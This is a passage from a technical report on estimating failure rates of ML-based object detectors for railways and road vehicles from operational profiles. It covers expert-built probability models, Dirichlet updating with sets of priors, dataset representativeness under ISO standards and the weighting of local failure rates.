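For a tendency, the penalty grows with the distance from the stated relationship. If both variables have a natural order, the solution matches their categories in that order, starting from one end. Suppose 10% of lines are urban, 30% regional, 40% freight and 20% high-speed, and that 25% of sections are sharply curved, 50% moderately curved and 25% straight. The urban lines get only sharp curves. The regional lines get the other 15 percentage points of sharp curves and 15 points of moderate ones. The freight lines get the remaining 35 points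 of moderate curves and 5 points of straight track, which leaves only straight track for the high-speed lines.

This is too tidy, since real high-speed lines do have some curves. Wiesbrock therefore lets the expert add noise. If i and j are the positions of two values in their respective orders, the algorithm gives their combination a starting weight of exp(−β(i − j)²). It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until the totals match the marginal distributions again. At β = 0 the variables are independent, and a higher β makes the dependence stricter. For winter and snow, the results are:

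| β | Probability of snow in winter | Share of all snow that falls in winter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.0125 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.034 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.047 | 94% |
| No noise | 0.05 | 100% |

An expert who thinks that snow falls "mostly in winter" could mean either of the middle rows. β has no everyday meaning, so it would be better to ask the expert for the percentage in the last column and calculate β from it.

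The marginal distributions can also contradict a rule. If an expert for an alpine line gave snow a probability of 0.30, snow outside winter would need a probability of at least 0.05. The transport algorithm would still return the best available table without reporting the contradiction. An engineer should therefore check how much probability the table assigns to combinations that the rule excludes.

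### Joining the pairs into a network

The last step combines the couplings into a distribution over all the variables. If y and z each depend on x, Wiesbrock's formula is

p(x, y, z) = p(x, y) · p(x, z) / p(x)

Let x be the season, y snow and z a low sun. Suppose the sun is low in 60% of winter inputs and 20% of the others, so it is low in 30% of inputs overall. If snow falls only in winter, the probability of snow and a low sun together is 0.05 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.03. If snow and sun position were independent, it would be 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The network's estimate is twice as high, even though no rule mentions both snow and a low sun.

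The formula assumes that snow and sun position are unrelated once the season is known. This is reasonable for the height of the sun, but the same assumption would be wrong for visibility because falling snow reduces it, so visibility needs its own link to precipitation. The links must also not form a circle, which Wiesbrock avoids by adding common causes such as season and time of day. A standard algorithm then sorts the variables so that each one comes after those it depends on, and calculates the conditional probabilities that the experts did not have to supply.

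### Generating test cases

To generate a test case, a program works through the network in this order. It may randomly pick a regional line first, then five sections with curvatures typical of such lines, then the weather. The result is an abstract case, such as a "fast" train on a "short, curved" section. To make it concrete, the program replaces each word with a value drawn uniformly from the range it stands for. In Wiesbrock's example, "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h and the program draws 87 km/h. Common conditions come up more often than rare ones, as in Musa's allocation of test cases to telephone operations.

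Before the 2026 report, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) described a pipeline that generates synthetic test data from a model of use. The pipeline comes from KI-LOK, a German project on certifying object recognition for railways. It draws abstract cases from a simple PEON, renders them in a three-dimensional simulation and passes the images to the detector. Nobody has to label the images, because the simulator already has the position of every object.

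Rendered images can still be unrealistic when the mix of conditions is correct. If the detector misses 2% of people in rendered snow and 6% in real snow, the estimated overall failure rate will be wrong even if the snow frequency is exactly right. The failure rates from rendered images need to be checked against at least some real recordings from each important condition.

### When to stop testing

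The tester also has to decide how many cases to draw. The earlier calculation gave about 30,000 failure-free tests for a limit of one failure in 10,000. That plan is hard on good components: a detector with half the permitted failure rate would get through without a failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock offers a criterion that limits both possible mistakes, rejecting a good detector and accepting a bad one. If the limit is p₀, the expected failure rate is p, and each mistake may happen at most 5% of the time, the number of tests is

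n ≥ 1.645² · (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

With p₀ = 0.0001 and p = 0.00005, n is about 315,000. That is ten times as many tests, but the detector may fail some of them.

The example by Wiesbrock and Großmann is far less strict. A developer estimates the failure rate in one condition at 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. The tester wants an 80% chance of confirming the claim if it is true and an 80% chance of rejecting it if it is false. Wiesbrock and Großmann require 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. But 513 failures are 5.5% of the tests, so a component with a failure rate just above the claimed range would still pass about half the time. Meeting the tester's aim would require a lower limit on failures.

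Testing each of the 80 weather conditions this way would take almost 750,000 tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore propose stratified sampling, which estimates a failure rate for each condition and combines the rates using the profile's weights. They recommend dividing up the tests by Neyman allocation. Its standard form makes the number of tests in a condition proportional to φ√(μ(1 − μ)), where φ is the probability of the condition and μ its failure rate. Suppose rain makes up 2% of inputs and has a failure rate of 10%, while the failure rate is 0.5% otherwise. Rain then gets 8% of the tests instead of 2%, and the tester needs about 15% fewer tests for the same precision than if the number in each condition were proportional to φ. The formula in their paper leaves out the square root, which makes the estimate only as precise as it would be with that proportional allocation.

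Nobody knows μ in advance, so it has to be estimated from a first round of tests. For a condition with n tests and no failures, Wiesbrock and Großmann use 1/(n + 1) instead of zero. This sensibly keeps the condition in the plan, but it would distort a final estimate of rare failures. If each of 80 conditions had 99 failure-free tests, the estimated overall failure rate would still be 1%.

A detector can also have an acceptable overall miss rate but work badly for one group of people. In Wiesbrock's example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement. In 2024, Wiesbrock and Großmann had translated the demand that skin colour should play no role into a uniform distribution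 of skin colours in the tests. Wiesbrock's later example shows why this is not enough, and he now requires the detector to meet the limit in each group separately.

### The uniformity hypothesis and old test results

Drawing a speed evenly between 50 and 150 km/h is harmless only if the detector fails equally often throughout that range. Wiesbrock calls this assumption the uniformity hypothesis, and it is why he advises splitting conditions finely. The idea comes from conventional software testing. Someone testing a braking system might divide speed into ranges such as 0 to 5 and 5 to 30 km/h, and assume that a test at 3.1 km/h has the same result as one at 4.9 km/h. A neural network can succeed on one image and fail on a very similar one, so Wiesbrock assumes only that the probability of failure is the same throughout each range.

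Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the detector as well as the railway. One network may do equally well at all speeds in a range, while another, trained mostly on slow trains, gets worse towards 150 km/h. The same ontology can therefore be fine enough for the first network but too coarse for the second. A tester can look for violations by splitting the results within a condition, for example at 100 km/h, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates clearly differ, the condition needs to be split. This check works only for recorded properties.

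If the hypothesis holds, a tester can correct old results when the tests had the wrong mix of conditions, as in the dog and cat example. Suppose 500 of 1,000 old tests had snow, with 40 failures, and the other 500 had no snow, with 5 failures. The raw failure rate is 4.5%, but if only 5% of inputs in use have snow, the corrected rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%.

An engineer can also use the profile to check whether the training data have the right mix of conditions. The engineer labels a random sample of training images by condition and compares the counts with the profile, using a standard test such as chi-squared. If the profile puts snow at 5%, a sample of 400 images should contain about 20 with snow, and a count of four would be very unlikely to occur by chance. To save work, the engineer can merge conditions first and label only those that the coarser profile distinguishes. A mismatch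 may come from the images or from the experts' estimates, so someone then has to consult weather records to find out which is wrong.

### The 2024 experiments

Conventional testers often use combinatorial selection to cover many conditions with few tests. In pairwise selection, every combination of values of any two variables appears at least once, and stricter versions do the same for any three or four variables. Rare values therefore appear in these test sets roughly as often as common ones. If precipitation has five classes, snow may appear in a fifth of the tests although it makes up only 5% of operation.

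Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, compared this kind of selection with PEONs. Wiesbrock and Großmann, who are among the paper's authors, describe the design. The researchers trained a network to recognise attributes of pedestrians in PETA, a public collection of labelled images. They built an ontology from the labels and produced two sets of probabilities for it, one by counting in PETA and the other from statistics on the web and their own experience. They then selected test images in five ways:

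- evenly across the ontology, as in combinatorial testing
- by PETA's marginal distributions only
- at random from PETA
- by the estimated marginal distributions only
- by the full estimated profile, including dependencies

The reference was the developer's accuracy of about 95.5%. The even selection gave a clearly different accuracy. Using the marginal distributions brought the result much closer to the reference, and it made little difference whether these came from counts or from the researchers' estimates. Adding the dependencies brought it closer still.

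Wiesbrock and Großmann also report a trial with CenterNet, an object detector, and COCO, a large image collection. They used a simple ontology with four classes (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory) and compared pairwise, three-way and four-way selection with random sampling, using the same number of images each time. The more combinations a test set had to cover, the less it resembled the original data. They conclude that combinatorial selection will never reproduce the accuracy reported by a developer.

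The pedestrian experiment gives limited support to the claim that rough probabilities can be good enough. All five test sets came from the network's training data, and the reference accuracy is for the same collection. The result therefore shows that a rough profile can reproduce accuracy on PETA, but it is weak evidence about accuracy on a street or a railway, where the images are new and their mix may differ from PETA's. An accuracy of 95.5% is also a much easier target than missing a person only once in a million cases, and rough profiles are not good enough for claims that strict.

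Combinatorial selection can also be used to find test sets that put a model under stress. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, did this successfully with images of handwritten digits. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, go further and want to concentrate on critical inputs, because they consider it infeasible to test on enough data to cover all real situations. Such test sets can still supply failure rates to weight by the profile if the tester records the condition of every test.

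### Where the numbers come from

Wiesbrock's sources are mostly public statistics, which often measure something other than the detector's inputs. He suggests deriving the probability of each time of day from its average length, and his sample table gives night a probability of 0.4, which is its share of hours. If trains run a quarter as often at night as during the rest of the day, the night share of train journeys is 0.4 × 0.25 / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6), or 14%. Similarly, freight lines can make up 40% of the network but carry a different share of the traffic.

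The right unit also depends on the requirement. Wiesbrock reads a sensitivity of 99.9999% as at most one miss in a million cases where a person is on the track. The relevant profile is then the distribution of conditions when someone is on the track, which may differ from the distribution over all journeys. For example, people may cross the line more often on summer evenings than in freezing rain. Accident reports or track workers might supply those numbers, but a weather service can't.

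Wiesbrock uses uniform distributions where he has no data, for example for the positions of signals and crossings and for the behaviour of cars. He also leaves out dependencies such as drivers slowing down before a crossing. He describes many of the probabilities in his report as only examples, and says the next step is a detailed test on a real AI system. The railway model therefore shows that experts can write down a complex profile, but not yet that such a profile predicts how often a detector fails.

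### Errors in the stated dependence

The winter and snow table makes it possible to calculate how much a wrong rule matters. Moving a probability of δ into the cell for snow in winter, with the marginal distributions unchanged, changes the overall failure rate by

δ · (f(winter, snow) − f(winter, no snow) − f(other, snow) + f(other, no snow))

where f is the failure rate in each cell. If snow adds seven percentage points to the failure rate in every season, the bracket is zero and the rule makes no difference. Suppose instead that the detector fails on 10% of inputs with snow in winter and on 1% of all others. The overall rate is then 1.11% with independence and 1.45% with snow only in winter. A wrong rule does the most damage when two conditions are much harder for the detector together than their separate effects suggest.

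A cautious assessor can assume the worst case instead of relying on the rule. The marginal distributions limit *a* to between 0 and 0.05, so the overall failure rate lies between 1% and 1.45%, and the assessor can use 1.45%. In larger tables, the transport algorithm can find the worst coupling if the assessor replaces the costs with failure rates and looks for the highest total. The assessor needs a failure rate for every combination of values, but doesn't need to judge which values go together.

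An error in one link can also change other probabilities in the network. If an expert forgets the link between season and snow, the probability of snow with a low sun falls from 0.03 to 0.015, although nobody made a statement about that pair. The gap can be much larger with more variables. Three difficult conditions with a probability of 0.05 each coincide in 0.0125% of inputs if they are independent, but in 5% if they always occur together, which is 400 times as often. A model without rules gives the lower figure.

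Measured frequencies can reveal many of these errors. Among 1,000 randomly chosen journeys, about 50 should have snow. All 50 would be in winter if snow fell only then, but only 12 or 13 would be if snow were independent of season. If 34 of the snowy journeys in the log were in winter, neither statement is right and a β of about 1 fits. Wiesbrock proposes estimating the noise by matching the model's correlation to that in the data.

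Such a comparison works well for single variables and for pairs of fairly common values. A combination expected about once in 100,000 journeys can hardly be checked against an ordinary log. The comparison also misses anything the ontology does not describe, unless someone looks through the recordings for situations that fit none of its classes.

When the log differs from the experts' estimates, the engineer has to decide how far to move the probabilities. A PEON gives snow a probability of 0.05 but doesn't state how many observations that estimate should count as, so it provides no rule for combining the estimate with the log. Dirichlet priors provide a rule by attaching a prior strength to the experts' frequencies.

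## Road-driving conditions: combining an expert prior with observed counts

A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any number, so it suits a list of conditions whose probabilities add up to one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, use it to estimate how often each condition occurs in the target operational domain. An expert supplies an expected frequency for each condition and a prior strength, and counts from recorded driving shift the estimates towards the observed frequencies. Few experts can defend one exact strength, so the researchers try a range of strengths and report a range of results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses sets of priors for language models.

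The expert's beliefs here concern only which inputs will occur. The detector's failure rates come in later, when the frequencies serve as weights.

### Updating a frequency

Let y be the frequency that the expert expects for a condition and s the prior strength. The Dirichlet prior has one parameter per condition, equal to s · y. If the condition appears in k of n records, Bayes' rule adds k to that parameter, and the updated mean is

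(s · y + k) / (s + n)

This is a weighted average of the expert's y and the observed share k/n, with weights s and n.

Suppose an expert puts the frequency of rainy urban nights at 0.10, with a strength between 5 and 20. The records are random moments from a fleet's driving, one per trip, and four of the first ten are rainy urban nights. At strength 5 the estimate is (0.5 + 4) / 15 = 0.30, and at strength 20 it is (2 + 4) / 30 = 0.20. If a longer log has 40 rainy urban nights in 200 records, the two estimates are 0.198 and 0.191. The choice of strength changes the estimate by ten percentage points after 10 records, but by less than one after 200.

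Strengths of 5 to 20 are modest. A prior frequency of 0.10 with strength 20 has a standard deviation of 0.065, so a true frequency of 0.02 or 0.20 would not be surprising. Someone with years of local weather and traffic data could justify a much higher strength.

The formula also assumes that the records are independent. If the 200 records came from 20 drives, with the same conditions throughout each drive, they would carry about as much information as 20 records. With four in 20, the estimate would be 0.15 to 0.18 instead of 0.19 to 0.20, so treating every record as independent would give the expert too little weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make this assumption and plan to relax it in later work.

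### A set of priors gives an interval

Each strength s defines a different prior, which Bayes' rule turns into its own posterior. The interval runs from the lowest posterior mean to the highest. As s rises, the posterior mean moves steadily from k/n towards y, so only the smallest and largest strengths are needed to find the interval.

The expert can also give a range for y. The table compares a fixed frequency of 0.10 with a range of 0.05 to 0.15, using strengths of 5 to 20 in both cases.

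| Rainy urban nights in the log | Estimate with y = 0.10 | Estimate with y from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| 20 of 200 | 0.10 | 0.095 to 0.105 |
| 40 of 200 | 0.191 to 0.198 | 0.186 to 0.199 |

These intervals show only how much the choice of prior matters; they are not margins of error. With one rainy urban night in ten records and y fixed at 0.10, every prior strength gives exactly 0.10, although ten records can't establish a frequency that precisely. After 40 such nights in 200 records, each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.027, four times the width of the interval from 0.191 to 0.198. Extending that interval by two standard deviations at each end gives a more realistic range of 0.14 to 0.25.

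### When the records contradict the expert

A single prior can hide a disagreement between expert and data. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016) illustrate this in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* with components that either work or fail. An engineer expects 75% of them to work and gives this belief the weight of 8 observations. If 12 of 16 tested components work, the updated mean stays at 0.75. If none of them works, the mean falls to 6/24 = 0.25. Both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the second looks as certain as the first, even though the test contradicted the engineer.

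A set of priors gives a wider interval when the observed counts conflict with the expert's expectation. With expected frequencies of 0.7 to 0.8 and strengths of 1 to 8, the interval is 0.73 to 0.77 after 12 successes and 0.04 to 0.27 after none. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) reports a similar result for lifetimes. Two failures at about the expected time narrow the set of distributions, while two very early failures leave it about as wide as before the test.

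Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give a formula for the width of the interval. In the notation used here, with strengths from s₁ to s₂ and expected frequencies from y₁ to y₂, it is

width = s₂(y₂ − y₁) / (s₂ + n) + d · n(s₂ − s₁) / ((s₁ + n)(s₂ + n))

where d is the distance from the observed share k/n to the nearest value in the expert's range, or zero if the share lies inside it. The first term comes from the vagueness of the expert's statement and depends only on the number of records. The second comes from the conflict. For 4 in 10 records and a range of 0.05 to 0.15, the terms are 0.067 and 0.083. Together they give a width of 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 the expert started with.

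If the strength is fixed, s₁ equals s₂ and the second term is zero. A range for y alone therefore gives the same width whether or not the records agree with the expert, as Walter and Augustin pointed out in 2009. The theorem by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allows ranges for both y and the strength, but their numerical example fixes y and varies only the strength. The first term is then zero, so all of the width comes from conflict between the expert and the records.

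A wide interval doesn't prove that the expert was wrong. With ten records, the observed frequency falls between 0.05 and 0.15 only if the count is exactly one. Even if the true frequency is 0.10, the count will be something else 61% of the time, and the formula will register a conflict.

A narrow interval also does not prove that the expert was right. If rainy urban nights had a frequency of 0.10, 200 records would contain about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 4.2. A count of 40 is nearly five standard deviations too high, so the expert's figure is almost certainly wrong for this fleet. Yet the interval is less than one percentage point wide, because 200 records outweigh the prior at any strength up to 20. An engineer should therefore also compare the counts directly with the expert's frequencies. An expert who was badly wrong about rainy urban nights may also be wrong about snow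 on country roads, for which the log may have too few records to correct the error.

### One strength for common and rare conditions

Every condition with a positive expected frequency keeps some probability even if it never appears in the log. This avoids the zero estimates that plain counting produces, but the remaining probability can be far too small. Suppose the expert expects a condition once in 1,000 records and the strength is 20. After 1,000 records without it, the estimate is 0.02 / 1,020, or one in 51,000, which is about a fiftieth of the expert's figure. But a condition with a true frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 records, so the log is compatible with the expert's figure.

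A Dirichlet prior has a single strength for the whole list of conditions, but the expert may know the frequency of dense fog from decades of weather records and have only a rough idea of the traffic. An engineer can instead give fog its own Beta prior and divide the remaining probability among the other conditions with a separate Dirichlet. If the fog prior has a strength of 10,000, then 1,000 records without fog would lower the estimate only from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

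The problem grows with the number of conditions. In the earlier example with ten variables, a million records and 50,000 conditions that appeared once, the Good–Turing estimate was that 5% of future inputs would fall in conditions missing from the archive. A Dirichlet prior of strength 20 gives all the missing conditions a combined probability of at most 20 / 1,000,020, or 0.002%. With a low strength, the estimates move quickly from the expert's values towards the observed frequencies, but conditions missing from the data get almost no probability.

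Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that real domains have many more variables than their example. They suggest modelling only the relevant dependencies, as with the Bayesian networks in the previous section, which leaves a few hundred probabilities to estimate with the records instead of millions.

### Sources for the expected frequencies

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list several sources for y. If an earlier system has driven in similar conditions, or a good simulation exists, engineers can use the proportions recorded there. Published statistics such as traffic surveys and weather archives can supply the frequencies of single factors. They cite Hiller and colleagues, who combine OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Where data are scarce, specialists can estimate how often each condition occurs, as a number or a range.

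Each of these sources can mislead. Records from 5,000 trips by an older fleet don't justify a prior strength of 5,000 if the new fleet has different routes or hours. An engineer could count each old trip as a tenth of a record, but would have to justify that fraction. Accident databases over-represent dangerous conditions, so they don't show how often people drive in each condition. The same records also shouldn't provide both the prior and the counts. If ten records, four of them from rainy urban nights, are used for both, the estimate stays at 0.40 but appears to rest on 20 observations.

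Expert statements are also hard to turn into numbers. In the researchers' example, an expert says that most operations take place on highways during the day. Their numerical example has 60% of driving on highways and 65% by day, but treats the two factors as independent, so only 39% of driving is on highways by day. An expert might agree with the first two figures and still have meant something else by "most". Asking how many of 100 random trips are on highways by day avoids the ambiguity.

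If experts give a range for the probability of every condition, the lower limits must add up to no more than one and the upper limits to at least one.

Walter and colleagues recommend a lower limit of 1 or 2 for the strength. Their rule for the upper limit uses the fact that the expert's range for y halves in width once the number of agreeing records equals the strength. One can therefore ask an expert who says "5% to 15%" how many agreeing records would halve the width of that range. If the expert answers 50, the upper limit is 50. Experts can answer this more easily than a question about the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

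When no credible information is available, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest giving all conditions the same expected frequency, which they describe as complete ignorance. Walter and colleagues reject that description for the two-outcome case, where a uniform prior expresses a specific belief that the probability is one half on average. The objection is stronger with many conditions, because the belief then depends on how someone divides them. If weather is classed as clear or adverse, a uniform prior implies that half of all driving is expected to be in adverse weather. Splitting adverse weather into rain, fog and snow raises that share to three quarters without any new information about the weather.

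Walter and colleagues prefer to let y range from almost 0 to almost 1. With an upper strength of 20, four rainy urban nights in ten records then give an interval of about 0.13 to 0.80, while 40 in 200 give about 0.18 to 0.27. The first interval is too wide to be useful, but it fairly reflects how little can be learned from ten records without prior knowledge.

### From condition frequencies to a failure rate

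The updated frequencies become the weights in the sum from the first section. As an illustration with invented failure rates, let a detector fail on 5% of inputs on rainy urban nights and on 0.5% of all others. If rainy urban nights have a frequency of θ, the overall failure rate is

0.05 · θ + 0.005 · (1 − θ) = 0.005 + 0.045 · θ

| Basis for θ | Frequency θ | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
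| Expert alone | 0.10 | 0.95% |
| After 4 in 10 records | 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.40% to 1.85% |
| After 40 in 200 records | 0.191 to 0.198 | 1.36% to 1.39% |

With more conditions, all the frequencies have to come from the same prior. It would be a mistake to take the upper end of each condition's interval and add up the results, because the frequencies could then total more than 1. In this example, the upper ends are 0.30 for rainy urban nights and 0.80 for everything else, which add up to 1.10.

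If the expert gives a fixed y for every condition, the overall failure rate is quicker to calculate, because it is also a weighted average of the rate under the expert's frequencies and the rate under the observed shares. The first is 0.95%, and the second is 2.3% for 4 in 10. At strength 5 the overall rate is (5 × 0.95% + 10 × 2.3%) / 15 = 1.85%, and at strength 20 it is 1.40%. This works for any number of conditions, and the highest and lowest rates again lie at the ends of the range of strengths. If y has a range as well, a small optimisation can find the worst set of frequencies that adds up to one.

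The interval after 200 records is only 0.03 percentage points wide, and again it excludes the random variation in the log. The wider range of 0.14 to 0.25 for θ gives an overall rate of 1.1% to 1.6%. Even this range treats the failure rates as known. If a tester had estimated the 5% failure rate from 200 images, its standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, which would add another 0.3 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. The section on a driving-safety monitor covers priors on failure rates.

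### Representativeness in road-vehicle standards

The same frequencies can be used to judge a test set. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has already marked for revision, lists nine properties of datasets, including representativeness, completeness, accuracy and independence. A dataset is representative if its distribution matches, without bias, the environment it is meant to capture.

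Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises what developers must do. They must identify the relevant properties, analyse where a dataset's shortfalls could cause a safety requirement to fail, and set dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortfalls. They must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. None of these obligations sets a maximum distance between a dataset and the conditions of use.

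Hawkins gives a worked example of a detector for stop signs on British roads. He requires images "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads. To validate them, the developers compare the camera that took them with the vehicle's camera and remove signs that British roads don't have. These steps make the images relevant, but don't establish whether rain or glare is as common in them as in Britain.

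Other requirements in the same example make frequencies in the data differ from those in use. For balance, each type of sign should appear equally often. For completeness, the data should include every viable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign. Multiplying the levels gives up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, most of them rare. Hawkins doesn't want the verification data balanced in this way, but he does add extra images of extreme and difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. To estimate performance in use, the tester therefore has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

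Frequencies do matter at one point. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and converting this to a probability per sign requires knowing how many signs the vehicle will pass. If the limit were one miss in 1,000 miles, a vehicle that passes 100 stop signs in that distance could miss 1% of them, while one that passes 500 could miss only 0.2%.

A second standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, sets out how to describe an operational design domain and relates it to the target operational domain. It requires developers to check coverage by comparing their test scenarios with the design domain, and also recommends testing outside the domain. Coverage means that each kind of condition appears in the tests, so one scenario in snow can cover snow whether it makes up 0.1% or 10% of driving.

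*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires data for evaluating operational performance to contain the different conditions in the proportions expected in operation. Scenario-based testing has a different purpose. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) contrasts it with driving a large number of miles, which samples scenarios as they naturally occur. Testers who build a suite of scenarios deliberately choose difficult ones, and a suite that matched everyday driving would waste much of their effort on easy cases. For such a suite, knowing how far the mix departs from the profile, and in which conditions, is more useful than requiring a match.

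### Total variation distance

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance. If πₖ is the share of condition k in the suite and θₖ its frequency in the target operational domain, the distance is

D = ½ · Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

D is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no condition in common. It also equals the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any group of conditions. In the introductory example, 10% of the first tester's photographs were of dogs, compared with 42.9% in Germany, so D is 0.329.

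The distance D limits the error in a raw test score. The overall failure rates under the two mixes can differ by at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates in the individual conditions. For dogs and cats the failure rates are 15% and 5%, so the limit is 0.329 × 10 = 3.3 percentage points, which matches the difference between the first tester's 94% and the 90.7% for Germany.

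The comparison covers only conditions that lie in both the target and the design domain. This is reasonable for a suite that tests the system within its limits, but a fleet that spends 3% of its time outside those limits needs separate estimates of that share and of how the system behaves there.

### The 32-condition example

The numerical example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues uses the 32 conditions described in the first section, formed from weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. The expected frequencies reflect some dependence between these factors. Adverse weather has a probability of 25% on highways and 37.5% on urban roads, heavy traffic is more common at night than by day, and speed depends on the type of road. Eight probabilities determine all 32 frequencies. For instance, the expected frequency of adverse weather on an urban road at night is 0.375 × 0.40 × 0.35 =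 0.053. The prior strength ranges from 5 to 20.

The researchers then generate a suite of 1,600 synthetic scenarios in which difficult conditions are deliberately too common. They multiply the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15, and rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The total variation distances between this suite and the updated frequencies for the target domain are:

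| Prior strength | Distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.0045 |

They conclude that the mismatch is below 0.5% and that the suite is highly representative. This is surprising because the suite deliberately oversamples five kinds of difficulty. The match is also much closer than chance would normally allow. A random sample of 1,600 scenarios drawn from the expected frequencies would typically be at a distance of about 0.05, or 5%, from them.

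The explanation appears to be that the counts used to update the target domain are the suite's own. The paper defines no other counts, and the arithmetic fits. If k is the suite's count for a condition and n = 1,600, the difference between the updated frequency and the suite's share is

(s · y + k) / (s + n) − k/n = s / (s + n) · (y − k/n)

The total variation distance must then equal s / (s + 1,600) times the distance between the suite and the expert's frequencies. Dividing the published distances, in their unrounded form, by s / (s + 1,600) gives 0.366, 0.365 and 0.366, which agree to within rounding. With separate records of real driving, the distance would not shrink towards zero with the prior strength unless those records happened to have the same mix as the suite. (The paper also prints 0.0031 for a strength of 15, where the pattern gives 0.0034.)

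If this reading is right, the example compares the suite with a copy of itself that the prior has shifted very slightly. Almost any suite would do well on this comparison, so the result can't show that the suite is representative. For example, a suite with no night scenarios but otherwise the expected mix would be 0.35 away from the expert's frequencies, because night has an expected frequency of 0.35. At a prior strength of 20, its reported distance would be 0.35 × 20 / 1,620 = 0.0043, slightly better than the published 0.0045. Even a suite with no condition in common with the expert's frequencies would have a distance of at most 0.0123. The researchers write that badly mismatched suites would push the distance towards its upper bound, but that can happen only if the counts for the target domain come from a source other than the suite.

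The figure of about 0.366 is also hard to reconcile with the set-up described in the paper. Applying the paper's multipliers to the stated probabilities puts the suite only about 0.11 away from the expert's frequencies, so the published distances are more than three times as large as that set-up would produce, even with the suite's own counts.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to study the dependence between the two distributions, since both often come from the same limited set of real-world data. They warn that treating the distributions as independent can conceal shared biases and make gaps harder to find. ISO/PAS 8800 has a related property, independence, which Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* as preventing information from leaking between datasets. One of their examples of a leak is placing successive frames of one video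 in both the training and the test set. Using one set of scenarios as both the test suite and the evidence about real driving is a similar fault.

The updating rule is unaffected, and the remedy is to count conditions in trips that were not used to build the suite. If those trips matched the expert's frequencies, the distance for the suite as described would be about 0.11 at every prior strength. If the failure rates range from 0 to 5%, a raw score on the suite could then be wrong by up to 0.11 × 5, or about half a percentage point. That error may be acceptable for a detector that is allowed to fail on 2% of inputs. But it is about fifty times a limit of one in 10,000, and to meet that limit the tester would have to weight the results by condition instead of using the raw score.

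## A two-dimensional test problem: weighting local failure rates by the profile

A detector's failure rate usually varies within a condition as broad as "urban, night, rain". In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore divide the input space into thousands of tiny cells. They estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell and the classifier's failure rate there, multiply the two, and sum the results over all cells. Dong and colleagues extend the method and discuss its assumptions in detail.

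Both papers start with a simple problem that Siemens set as a student challenge in 2021. An assessor secretly chooses a region of a square with sides of length 1 and a probability distribution over the square. The assessor draws points from this distribution and labels them red inside the region and green outside. Entrants train a classifier on the labelled points and must justify an upper bound on the probability that it gets the next point wrong. Calling a red point green is dangerous, like driving past a stop signal, while the opposite mistake is costly but not dangerous. Siemens suggests that a limit of one in 1,000 could be enough for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses need far lower limits.

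The hidden distribution is the operational profile, and the probability the teams had to bound is λ. The challenge leaves out most difficulties of real perception, since every label is correct, the two classes don't overlap, and the points are independent draws from the profile. Even so, none of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that met a target of one in 1,000. More than half of the classifiers did worse on new points than their teams had estimated.

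### Three cells

Three cells are enough to show the calculation:

| Cell | Probability | Local failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |

A cell's local failure rate is the chance that the classifier misclassifies a random input from that cell. Weighted by the profile, the three rates add up to λ = 0.0227. Their unweighted mean is 0.070, about three times as high, because it gives the rare cell C the same weight as the common cell A. Only a tenth of the inputs fall in C, but they account for 88% of the failures.

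### Four steps from points to a bound

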